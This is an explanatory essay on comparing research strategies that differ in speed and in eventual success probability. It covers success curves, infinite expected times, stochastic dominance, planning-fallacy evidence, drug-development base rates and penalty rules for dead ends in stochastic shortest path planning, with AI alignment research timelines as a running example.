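# Comparing research strategies that differ in speed and in chance of success

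## Why a success probability and an average time are not enough

Research planners often have to choose between a strategy that may succeed soon but probably will not and one that is more likely to succeed but takes much longer. They face this choice in medicine, energy technology and public policy. It is especially pressing in research meant to make advanced AI safe before anyone builds it, because a good result that arrives late may be useless. Planners usually summarize each strategy by its probability of success and the average time it takes. These two numbers leave out much of what the choice depends on, and the average time is hard to define.

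Two invented strategies show why. Fast rests on an idea that is workable with probability 0.4. If the idea is workable, success can come at any moment, at a constant rate, and takes 4 years on average. Slow rests on a sounder idea, workable with probability 0.8, but its team needs 5 years of preparation before success is possible at all, and then a further 15 years on average. With t in years from the start:

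- Fast: F(t) = 0.4(1 − e^(−t/4))
- Slow: F(t) = 0.8(1 − e^(−(t−5)/15)) after year 5, and 0 before it

The *success curve*, F(t), is the probability that a strategy has succeeded by time t. If work continues without limit, the curve approaches the *eventual success probability*, which is 0.4 for Fast and 0.8 for Slow.

| Year | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 0% |
| 10 | 37% | 23% |
| 15 | 39% | 39% |
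| 20 | 40% | 51% |
| 30 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 40% | 76% |
| no limit | 40% | 80% |

Computer scientists draw the same kind of curve when they test optimisation algorithms. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) plot the share of problems that an algorithm has solved within each budget of computation. They keep failed runs in the denominator, so a curve may level off well below 100%. They also point out that such a curve can be read in two ways. It shows the chance of success by a given date, which at year 10 is 37% for Fast and 23% for Slow. It also shows how long a strategy takes to reach a given chance of success. Fast reaches 30% after about five and a half years and Slow after twelve. Slow reaches 50% shortly before year 20, but Fast never reaches it.

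A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If Fast is workable, its hazard rate stays at 0.25 a year. For someone who does not know whether Fast is workable, the rate starts at 0.10 and falls to 0.04 by year 5 and about 0.01 by year 10, because each year without success makes it more likely that Fast is unworkable. Medical statisticians use the same formula for relapse, where patients who never relapse count as cured. *survextrap*, a paper on software for extrapolating survival data, describes this "mixture cure model" and notes that the same curve arises if nobody is cured and everyone's hazard falls towards zero, so data on when events happen cannot distinguish the two explanations. The 60% chance that Fast never succeeds could therefore reflect a flaw present from the start, or a chance of success that declines over time.

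In the first story, if Fast is unworkable, it is in a *dead end*, a state from which a strategy can no longer succeed, whether or not anyone knows it. Its team may keep working for years without finding out.

The value of a success also depends on when it comes. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a success loses value through delay. At 5%, a one-year delay removes about a twentieth of the value. The *deadline* is the date after which success no longer counts.

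### The expected time to success is infinite

Suppose a funder asks for the expected time to success, meaning the plain average over everything that could happen, including the cases in which success never comes. That average equals the area between the success curve and the line at 100%:

E[T] = ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt, from 0 to infinity

For Fast, 1 − F(t) never drops below 0.6, so each further year adds at least 0.6 of a year to the average time, which is therefore infinite. For Slow, each year adds at least 0.2 of a year, so its average is also infinite. Even a one-in-a-million chance of permanent failure makes the average infinite, so the average cannot distinguish a strategy that almost always succeeds from one that almost never does.

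Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes courses of action under uncertainty, long avoided this difficulty by assuming that some plan is certain to reach the goal. Its standard model, the stochastic shortest path problem, is to find the plan that reaches a goal at the lowest average cost when actions have random outcomes. *Path Planning for Minimizing the Expected Cost until Success* (2018) states explicitly that the expected cost has a definite value only if the path ends somewhere that guarantees success. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) dropped the assumption in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of repeated choices with random results.) Their example is an ascent of Mount Everest by climbers who assign infinite cost to their own deaths. No plan removes the risk of death, so every plan has infinite expected cost, and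 comparing expected costs cannot distinguish a careful plan from a reckless one.

Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, imagine running two algorithms on 100 problems. The first solves 99 of them in a second each, then runs for ten days on the last without solving it. The second runs for ten days on every problem and solves none. If a bug keeps all the long runs from ever finishing, both algorithms have an infinite average time, but almost everyone would still prefer the first.

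An obvious fix is to cap each run's time at some horizon and count every failure as having taken that long. With a 10-year horizon, Fast averages 7.5 years and Slow 9.4, so Fast looks better. With a 100-year horizon, Fast averages about 62 years and Slow 36. The order flips at a horizon of about 30 years, so the ranking depends on which horizon is chosen. Graham and colleagues object more fundamentally that the capped average penalizes time but gives no credit for an answer, so a run that succeeds just before the cap scores almost the same as a run that fails. Taken literally, it represents the preferences of someone who places no value on solving the problem.

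### Counting only the successes rewards giving up

The other common fix is to average over only the successful cases. This gives the *conditional expected time*, which is 4 years for Fast and 20 years for Slow. It is finite and easy to explain, and it is probably what most people mean when they say how long a project will take "if it works".

The conditional expected time, which is the average time to success if a strategy succeeds, can improve when the strategy gets worse. Suppose Slow's managers decide to abandon the work at the end of year 6. Success is then possible only during the sixth year, and its probability falls from 80% to about 5%. The conditional expected time also falls, from 20 years to about 5.5, which makes Slow appear nearly four times as fast.

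*Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (2019) gives the conditional expectation as a ratio. Here, the numerator is the sum of the times of the successful outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the denominator is the probability of success. The ratio is 16 divided by 0.8 for the full Slow programme and about 0.28 divided by 0.05 for the abandoned one. Quitting early removes the late successes, so the numerator shrinks proportionally more than the denominator. Quitting early also lowers the conditional expected time for Fast. A team that gives it a single year has a 9% chance of success and a conditional expected time of under six months.

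Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, found similar behaviour when the aim is to maximise a conditional average instead of minimising it. In their example, a coin toss leads to one of two branches. The first always reaches the goal and gives a fixed reward r. On the second, the decision-maker can stop at the goal at any time or gamble for one more unit of reward at a 50% risk of permanent failure. The conditional average is highest for someone who gambles exactly r + 2 times before stopping. If r is 10, that means twelve gambles in a row and a 1 in 4,096 chance of success, even though stopping immediately would guarantee success. Stopping early would add a low-reward success and lower the average. The best number of gambles also depends on the reward in the other branch, which the decision-maker can no longer reach. A programme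 therefore cannot use this criterion to decide step by step, since the best next move would depend on events that did not happen.

Reporting the eventual success probability next to the conditional time exposes the crude version of the trick, because readers can then see the 5%. But the two numbers don't show how the chance of success is spread over time. Suppose a third strategy has a 0.8 probability of success and, if it succeeds, does so exactly at year 20. Both of its numbers are the same as Slow's. By year 15, Slow has a 39% chance of having succeeded and the third strategy has none. By year 25, the third strategy's chance is 80% and Slow's is 59%. A planner who must have the result within 15 years should therefore choose Slow, while one who can wait 25 years should choose the third strategy.

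Hansen and colleagues do have a finite average that charges for failure. They imagine restarting the algorithm after every failed run until one succeeds, which gives

expected time = mean length of a successful run + ((1 − p)/p) × mean length of a failed run

where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. Quitting early no longer looks clever. Slow in six-year attempts would need about 18 failures for each success, or some 116 years in all. But the formula assumes that each attempt is an independent draw, as it roughly is when an algorithm starts again from a random point. If Slow's idea is unworkable, a second team that repeats it will fail for the same reason as the first, and the expected time is infinite again. The restart average suits a laboratory with a supply of unrelated ideas, each as good as Slow. It does not suit a bet on one idea.

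### When the curves settle the matter, and when they cross

Some strategies can be compared without computing an average. If one strategy's success curve is never below another's, the first strategy *dominates* the second, meaning it is at least as good for anyone who prefers success sooner, whatever their discount rate or deadline. Economists usually apply dominance to amounts of money. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) says that X has first-order stochastic dominance over Y if, for every threshold, X has at least as high a chance as Y of exceeding it. Shorter waiting times are better, so the dominant strategy is the one with the higher curve.

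To prove this, suppose that failure is worth zero and that a success at time t is worth v(t), which never rises as t grows and eventually reaches zero. A strategy's expected value is then a weighted sum of the heights of its success curve, where the weight at each date is the amount by which v falls there. No weight is negative, so a curve that is higher everywhere cannot have a lower sum. Conversely, if a curve dips below its rival at even one date, someone whose deadline falls on that date will prefer the rival.

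Dominance also still works when averages fail, because it compares probabilities date by date and never adds up the infinite waits. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends it on similar grounds as a general theory of rational choice, with examples in which infinite values prevent expected-value reasoning from choosing an option but dominance still picks one.

Comparing success curves often fails to rank two strategies. Dietz and Matei (2015), in *Spaces for agreement*, repeat an example from the economist Haim Levy in which one prospect pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and fifty cents otherwise, while another pays one dollar for sure. Nearly everybody would take the first, but it does not dominate the second, because it carries a 1% risk of ending up with less than a dollar. Dietz and Matei study how far people who disagree about time and risk can still agree on climate policy.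 Their weakest assumption about time is that people are impatient. Under that assumption, their test for a single prize with an uncertain date reduces to comparing success curves.

Fast and Slow fail this test because Fast is ahead until just after year 15 and Slow is ahead from then on. The next assumption that Dietz and Matei consider, that impatience weakens as time passes, does not settle the choice either. It requires comparing the areas under the two curves up to each date, and Fast has the larger area until about year 30, after which Slow does. A funder who needs a result within ten years should back Fast, while one who values success equally at any time this century should back Slow.

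The way time is valued can change which strategy ranks best. Graham and colleagues tested this with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. They took 972 configurations of one solver, found the best configuration under each of four ways of valuing time, and then scored each winner by the other three. Some valuations were nearly interchangeable, but in the worst mismatch the chosen configuration delivered 63% of the value of the right one. In one track of a 2021 solver competition, every valuation they applied produced a different top three. These comparisons used thousands of measured run times. A research planner works with two or three curves, most of them guesses, and has less reason to expect the same ranking under different valuations of time.

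The planner therefore starts the comparison by drawing the curves, because every later step uses them. The second step is to choose a rule for weighing permanent failure against time saved, and the third is to decide how much less a result is worth if it comes later, usually with a discount rate. The planner then sets the deadline, which may be known, uncertain or movable. If the research concerns AI, capability progress (growth in what AI systems can do) can both bring the deadline closer and speed up the research, so the planner has to adjust the curves and the deadline together. After these steps, the planner can decide whether to wait for better odds, run Fast and Slow side by side, or begin with one and switch.

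## Estimating the chance of success at each date

Fast and Slow came with their success curves already drawn. A planner with a real strategy has to build the curve, and can do so from four estimates:

1. w, the chance that the approach can work at all
2. m, the shortest time in which it could succeed, however many people join
3. G(s), the spread of durations, meaning the share of workable projects that finish within s years after that minimum
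4. u, the chance that the people who need a success recognise it and use it

The success curve is the product of these:

F(t) = w × u × G(t − m) after year m, and 0 before it

For Slow, w is 0.8, m is 5 years and G is an exponential spread with a mean of 15 years. For Fast, w is 0.4, m is zero and the mean is 4 years. Both strategies have u = 1, which generously assumes that people use every success immediately. If people used only three quarters of Slow's successes, and only after a year, its chance at year 20 would fall from 51% to 36%.

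It helps to keep the four numbers apart because money and staff affect them differently. A bigger budget can speed up a workable project, but it cannot make an unworkable idea workable, and it may not shorten the minimum at all. (The estimate of w should also fall as years pass without success, which matters when a planner is deciding whether to switch.)

### Work that more people cannot shorten

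In *serial work*, the steps must follow one another, so extra staff cannot replace time. Planners often measure projects in person-years, which hides this limit because 1,000 person-years could mean ten people for a century or a thousand people for one year. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, illustrated the limit in 2022 with a toy model of *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

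Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in 5-year chunks that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 form four 25-year chunks that can also run at the same time, but within each chunk every step depends on the one before.

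If n researchers divide the work perfectly, the earliest they can finish is after 1,000/n years or 25 years, whichever is longer:

| Researchers | Earliest completion |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years |
| 400 | 25 years |
| 4,000 | 25 years |

Each new recruit brings the finish closer until the team reaches 40 people. Beyond that, more recruits only finish the parallel part earlier. A team of 184 would complete that part in five years, but 180 of them would then have nothing to do for the next twenty years while the other four kept working.

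Soares used the model to argue against researchers who defend work that speeds up AI on the grounds that it helps alignment even more. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare. A project then completes all 900 person-years of parallel research but brings AGI two years closer. The project has done nine tenths of the total work, but the serial chunks determine the finishing date. They still need 25 years and now have only 24, so alignment fails.

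The loss is total because the model puts the deadline right next to the completion date. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would make no difference, and if it were 20 years away, the serial work would already be too late. In general, bringing a deadline D forward by two years lowers the chance of success by F(D) − F(D − 2), the amount by which the success curve F rises in those two years. For Slow with a deadline at year 26, the chance of success falls from 60.3% to 57.5%. Parallel work that raised Slow's chance of being workable from 80% to 84% would make up for it. The toy model shows that a small loss of time can outweigh a very large gain in parallel work, but how often it does depends on where the deadline falls and how wide the spread is. One of Soares's critics asked him for numbers because many actions shift the date of AGI slightly and their other effects may be larger.

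Soares argues more broadly from the history of science that general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed someone to withdraw for years to rework the basic concepts. He also thinks fields tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a generation trained in them is skilled enough to see the problem and young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, they would be hard to fit into five years however large the field, and he considers even 25 years fast. He expects a handful of years at best between the first rudimentary AGI and the point at which alignment must work. His examples are good ones for theoretical work, but they are selected cases, and he considers work that stays close to observing current systems much easier to divide among researchers.

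Critics have questioned whether alignment needs the theoretical work. Less rigorous methods might be enough to make the first human-level systems safe, and researchers could then use those systems to prepare for stronger ones. In that case, the minimum work needed before the first deadline could take far less than 25 years. Another objection is that fewer than two years might be lost, because building AGI may also have serial parts, and research that only adds to the parallel parts would not bring AGI much closer. This objection is weak if developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods, because few serial steps would then remain.

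### Whether researchers stack

Soares also argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding able people does not bring a solution proportionally sooner, because each tends to pursue their own approach instead of extending someone else's. If he is right, adding researchers increases the number of attempts but does little to speed up any one of them.

Additional attempts can still greatly increase the chance of success. One proposal in reply was to fund a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, assuming that about 1% would succeed. If the teams' chances were independent, a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand would be almost certain of one. But teams trained on the same papers are likely to make the same mistakes, so the true figures would be lower. Adding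 teams also doesn't shorten the minimum duration, so if the work is a chain of steps that takes at least 25 years, even a thousand teams would not succeed by year 24.

The same respondent, drawing on experience in universities, put the odds that two competent researchers share an outlook and work well together at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. This is one person's impression, but at those odds a field of ten researchers, which has 45 possible pairs, would probably contain no productive match. A field of a hundred has 4,950 pairs and would contain about 5 to 25 matches. Soares may therefore have been right that researchers did not stack in a very small field, but this may not remain true as the field grows.

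Other suggestions aim to shorten the serial work. Assistants could take over a researcher's chores, and expert tutors could answer in an hour what would otherwise take a week of reading. These measures save some time on each step, though nobody has measured how much. Another reply is that countries at war have sped up engineering projects enormously by adding people. Defenders of Soares's view answer that engineers need a well-specified problem, which alignment does not have yet. They agree that large numbers of engineers could work at once after somebody has worked out what a solution would look like. On their account, that serial part comes first, so hiring helps least at the start.

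Both sides of this exchange treat the divisibility of research as more or less fixed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that it can improve. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, examines technological progress once AI systems do the research. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by a constant proportion, however many there already are. He finds this implausible because two teams that discover the same thing have made only one discovery. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

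In his model, useful research effort is therefore the smaller of two quantities: the effort available, and the effort that people can divide, coordinate and put back together with current tools. He calls those tools "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, because engineers could test many changes at once instead of one after another. What follows from automating research depends on how fast the tools improve:

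- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, coordination never holds progress back.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, only less sharply.
- If they improve just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

On this view, the 25 years in Soares's model reflects present methods, and better methods might shorten it. But Trammell's argument also supports Soares, because a problem can absorb only so many researchers at any given date, and raising that limit takes research that is itself hard to divide. More computers allow more experiments to run at once, but each experiment still contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones. AI researchers could share code and results instantly, which would probably give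 a large one-time gain, although copies of one model would also share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He believes that progress has usually been held back more by a lack of researchers than by a lack of ways to coordinate them, but he calls this a judgement and says that hardly anyone has studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when added agents start to duplicate each other's work. Until someone runs such a test, a planner should give m as a range and say which steps produce it.

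### How well people forecast their own projects

Estimates of how long a project will take usually come from the people who know it best. The *planning fallacy* is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students close to finishing their honours theses and asked each for a best estimate of the submission date, and for the dates if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could.

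| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times their best estimate. That average leaves out four who had not finished two semesters later, so it is a conditional expected time and understates the delay. Half the students missed even their worst-case dates. *Backward planning* summarises later studies that found the same tendency in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

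Students who predicted a longer time still generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. But even when both teams are optimistic, the bias can change which strategy is better under a fixed deadline, because a shared delay does more harm to the strategy that needs more of the available time. Suppose that Fast and Slow both take 1.6 times as long as planned. The point at which Slow overtakes Fast then moves from year 15 to about year 24. A funder with a 20-year deadline should now choose Fast, which has a 38% chance of success against 31% for Slow, whereas the original figures favored Slow by 51% to 40%.

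Buehler and colleagues also found that they could eliminate the bias by having participants connect their past experience with the prediction at hand. Outsiders made more use of past experience without prompting, but they overestimated how long other people would take. A second forecast from an outsider is therefore useful, though it may be too pessimistic.

Scientists who run clinical trials face a forecasting task much closer to research planning. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* uses probabilities that principal investigators, the scientists who lead trials, gave within seven months of registering their studies. About one in six of those contacted replied, 740 in total. The paper grades their forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event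 occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The investigators scored 0.25 on their trials' primary outcomes, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on timelines. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so their forecasts were no better than that on primary outcomes and far worse on timelines. A forecaster who gave a 72% chance to something that never happened would score 0.52. Because the response rate was low, these results may not hold for investigators in general, but the respondents were experienced and were forecasting their own work, and they erred towards optimism on all three questions. A team's own estimate of w warrants about as much caution as its estimate of the date.

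### What drug development records add

Drug developers have unusually good records of how often projects succeed. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials: Phase 1 tests safety, Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a given disease, and Phase 3 tests it in larger populations. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analysed 406,038 database entries on 21,143 compounds from 2000 to 2015. They found that 13.8% of the industry's programmes, each consisting of one drug for one disease, went from Phase 1 to approval.

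That average covers very different projects. Cancer programmes succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for all others. Cancer drugs also spent longer in trials, with a median of 13.1 years, compared with medians of between 5.9 and 7.2 years for other disease areas. Slow is more likely to succeed in the running example only because the example defines it that way. In practice, a long schedule is no reason for a planner to think a project is more likely to succeed.

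The overall success rate of drugs entering trials was about the same in the 2010s as in the 1960s. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 32 publications and found that about 90% of these drugs failed in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. A forecast based on the 1960s success rate would have been about right for the 2010s but only half the actual rate for the 1980s. Several of the researchers work for organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, which gives them an interest in the causes of failure, and the datasets they combined overlap. Even so, their failure rate is close to the 86% implied by Wong and colleagues' figures.

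The causes of failure help to estimate u, the chance that people use a success. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biology, mainly drugs that did not work or were unsafe. The other 23% or so had commercial, strategic, undisclosed or other non-biological causes. About 21 of every 100 drugs that enter trials therefore stop for these reasons, more than twice as many as reach the market. Some of the 21 would have failed anyway, but others may have worked. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average time from Phase 1 to approval of 10.5 years for 2011–2020, including 1.3 years for the regulatory process.

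Experts can predict to some extent whether an idea will be used. In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success of New Product Ideas*, advisers at an assistance programme for inventors rated ideas on 37 attributes and forecast which would reach the market. Among the 559 ideas with known outcomes, those with better forecasts reached the market more often. The advisers did better than investigators judging their own trials, perhaps because they were judging other people's inventions.

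### Errors in the arithmetic

Analysts often calculate a drug's overall chance of success by multiplying its chances in each phase. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models in Early Development* reports that other analysts used this method on 9,985 phase transitions and got 9.6%. The multiplication is correct if each rate counts only drugs that passed the previous phase. Planners go wrong when they estimate each phase separately and multiply as if the phases were independent.

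Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound idea passes each of three stages with probability 0.9, and an unsound one with probability 0.1. Each stage then has a 50% chance of success overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The true chance of passing all three is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, because an idea that passes the first stage is probably sound and so likely to pass the others. When any one success is enough, assuming independence overestimates the chance of success. If three teams each try a single stage of the same idea, that assumption gives an 87.5% chance of at least one success, but the true chance is 63.5%.

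Gaps in the records cause a different problem. Wong and colleagues estimated the success rate from their own database in two ways, and got 6.9% by multiplying the observed success rates for each phase and 13.8% by tracing each programme from start to finish. They explain that an approved drug with no recorded Phase 2 trial must have passed that phase or had good reason to skip it, but multiplying the observed rates does not count it as a Phase 2 success.

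The estimated chance of success also depends on the starting point. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives industry success rates of 66%, 44%, 26%, 72% and 91% for the successive stages from the first toxicity test to launch, which multiply to 4.9%. The chance is 7.5% when counted from the first human dose and 17% from the first dose in a patient. Durations depend on the starting point even more. In *Timelines of translational science*, the median time to a drug's first approval was 8 years from the start of clinical trials and 36 years from the beginnings of the underlying technology.

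Planners also give a single date when the possible dates vary widely. Calling Slow "a 20-year project" gives only its conditional expected time, but a tenth of its successes would come before year 7 and another tenth after year 39. Development times in real projects vary about as widely. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* covers 81 development histories of medicines registered in the European Union, with a median clinical development time of 7.3 years. A quarter took less than 4.4 years and a quarter took more than 12.3. The two fastest, both COVID-19 vaccines, took eight months, and the slowest, an antibiotic, took more than 18 years.

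A chance of success can mislead if it is given without a date. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* followed 113 drug combinations from their early trials and estimated that 12.4% would eventually gain approval. At the time of the survey, only two (1.8%) had been approved. The 12.4% estimate has a confidence interval from 0% to 25.5% because it depends largely on future approvals.

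### Research with no precedent

The usual way to correct an optimistic schedule is to ask how long similar projects took and ignore the reasons the new one is supposed to be different. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends this, but only for work that broadly resembles earlier projects. Alignment research has no record of completed attempts to make an AGI safe. Using a success rate from medicine would be arbitrary, since rates there range from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

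The tendency to forecast dates too early probably applies to unfamiliar problems too, because it appears in tasks as different as student theses and clinical trials, and unfamiliarity shouldn't make people more realistic. A planner can also find precedents for parts of the work. Hiring a team, running a series of experiments and training a new researcher all have known durations, and m must be at least the total duration of the steps that have to be done in sequence.

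The technologies in *Timelines of translational science* took a median of 25 years to become established, which happens to be the length of Soares's serial chunks. But all of them led to approved drugs, so the sample leaves out technologies that never matured, and the study does not show whether larger teams would have been faster. With enough money and urgency, COVID-19 vaccine developers cut clinical development from a typical seven years to eight months, but they were using vaccine technologies that other scientists had spent decades developing.

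The chance of use is harder to estimate for alignment than for medicine. A regulator decides whether a drug works, but there is no agreed test of whether an AGI is safe, so a team could wrongly believe it had succeeded. A sound method also helps only if developers apply it. Sceptics doubt that every company and state training AI would do so. Others reply that developers will adopt a method that adds little cost and makes their systems more useful, so u depends partly on the method's cost.

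The planner can't get w, the chance that an untried idea works, from past records, but may not need a precise value. With a 20-year deadline, Fast has a 40% chance of success. Slow has a higher chance if its w is above about 63% and the rest of its curve is unchanged. Panel members who disagree about whether Slow's w is 70% or 90% can therefore still agree to back Slow. If their estimates are 50% and 80%, they need to settle whether w is above that threshold.

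## Choosing a rule when a strategy can fail for good

A planner who has drawn the success curves still has to decide how much longer to wait for a better chance of success. Researchers in automated planning study this choice as the *stochastic shortest path problem with dead ends*. The problem consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the cost of each action, and one or more goal states where the process ends. A plan, or policy, assigns an action to every state it can reach. In research, a state might be a programme's progress so far, an action might be the next experiment, and its cost might be the years it takes.

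Kolobov and colleagues show that a planner can still minimize expected cost if at least one plan avoids every dead end from the starting point, because any plan that risks a dead end has infinite expected cost and is ruled out. If every plan risks a dead end, as in their Everest example, the planner needs another rule.

Fast and Slow can both fail for good. In the planning model, each begins with a random move, which leads to a dead end with probability 0.6 for Fast and 0.2 for Slow.

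### Success first, time as a tie-breaker

The simplest rule puts probability ahead of everything else. With P for the eventual success probability and C for the conditional expected time:

Prefer A to B if P(A) > P(B), or if P(A) = P(B) and C(A) < C(B)

Planners call this rule *lexicographic* because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Kolobov and colleagues proposed it for failures too terrible to put a price on, and Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed essentially the same rule in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) describes a later variant that breaks ties by the average cost of all runs, including those that fail. This makes sense if salaries are also paid in failed years.

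The rule favours Slow, which has an 80% chance of success, over Fast, which has a 40% chance. It also removes the reward for quitting early, because abandoning Slow after year 6 would cut its chance of success to about 5%.

But a planner who follows the rule must accept any delay for any gain in the probability of success. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove this in *GUBS* with two actions. One is certain to reach the goal but costs more than L. The other costs one unit and succeeds with a probability above 1 − δ. The planner must choose the first action however large L is and however small δ is. If cost is measured in time, the planner must choose certain success in a million years over a 99.9999% chance of success tomorrow.

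Freire and Delgado also describe a person who has to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge, or walk part of the way and swim. Each extra metre upstream makes the swim safer, but only the bridge is perfectly safe, so a person following the rule always walks to the bridge.

Research planners also have to guess the probabilities. If time only breaks ties, it will almost never count, because two estimates almost never tie exactly. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point between guesses could then outweigh a century's delay. Treating close probabilities as ties does not help much, because it can make the planner's preferences circular. Suppose three strategies have chances of success of 80%, 76% and 72% and take 20, 10 and 5 years, and the planner ignores gaps below five percentage points. The planner prefers the 76% strategy to the 80% one, and the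 72% strategy to the 76% one, because they are faster, but prefers the 80% strategy to the 72% one because that gap is eight points.

### A price on failure

Kolobov and colleagues' other proposal is to give failure a finite price, D, in the same units as the cost of the work:

expected cost = expected time spent + (1 − p) × D

Here p is the plan's chance of success. Their example is someone who has an expensive concert ticket and remembers on the day that the concert is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but they may miss the connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight is the sensible choice.

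The penalty sets the exchange rate between time and probability. Each percentage point of success saves D/100 in expected penalties, so a penalty of 50 years makes a point worth half a year of expected time. To apply this to the running example, suppose that a failure costs D years in total, including whatever time its team spends before giving up:

- Fast: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × D = 1.6 + 0.6D
- Slow: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × D = 16 + 0.2D

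The two strategies are equal when the penalty D is 36 years. With a penalty of 20 years, Fast comes to 13.6 years and Slow to 20, so Fast is better. With a penalty of 50 years, Fast comes to 31.6 years and Slow to 26, so Slow is better.

Adding a penalty of D only on arrival at a dead end can make a state count as worse than a dead end even though success is still possible from it. For example, suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which exceeds D however large D is. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the planner give up in any state for a penalty of D, so that no state's expected cost can exceed D.

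D is then the longest time the planner would wait for a certain success rather than give up now, and a funder can at least try to estimate it. If D is less than 4 years, neither Fast nor Slow is worth starting. Fast is the better choice if D is between 4 and 36 years, and Slow is better if D is above 36 years.

A planner who picks the penalty D without such a question in mind can get a surprising result. Kolobov and colleagues compare an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time with one that costs 3 and always succeeds. If D is 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the rule treats the two actions as equally good. They know of no principled way to choose D, and Otsubo adds that the link between the penalty and the resulting chance of failure is unclear. The tie is reasonable if the planner really would give up rather than accept a cost above 4, but it is a mistake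 if they chose 4 because it looked large next to 1 and 3.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give a more worrying example. A safe route always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky one reaches it 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10 for failure, the risky route has an expected cost of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19. It is less likely to succeed and slower when it does, but it has a lower expected cost than the safe route because its failures come early.

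Kolobov and colleagues' option of giving up would prevent this result, because a planner could accept a penalty of 10 at the start instead of 19 or 20. The example is a reason to be careful with models that penalize failure without offering that option.

If D is infinite, expected costs again can't be used to choose a strategy, so Kolobov and colleagues switch to the success-first rule. They also prove that a large enough finite penalty always leads to the same plans. For Fast and Slow, any D above 36 years is enough. D must exceed the difference in expected time divided by the difference in probability of success, so the required penalty grows quickly as the probabilities get closer. If another strategy had a chance of success one percentage point higher than Slow's but an expected time 20 years longer, the planner would choose it over Slow only if D exceeded 2,000 years.

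This equivalence can make the success-first plan faster to compute. On 21 test problems from planning competitions, Kolobov and colleagues found that a penalty of 500 always produced the success-first plan, at least ten times faster than solving for it directly. Both approaches are still in use. In *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Pereira and de Barros (2026) built a learning algorithm on each, and both algorithms reached the goal more reliably than standard methods in environments with dead ends.

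### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado wanted a rule that gives success priority but still lets a planner trade a little probability for a lot of time. Their model, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), scores each possible outcome:

U = u(C) + K if the outcome reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not

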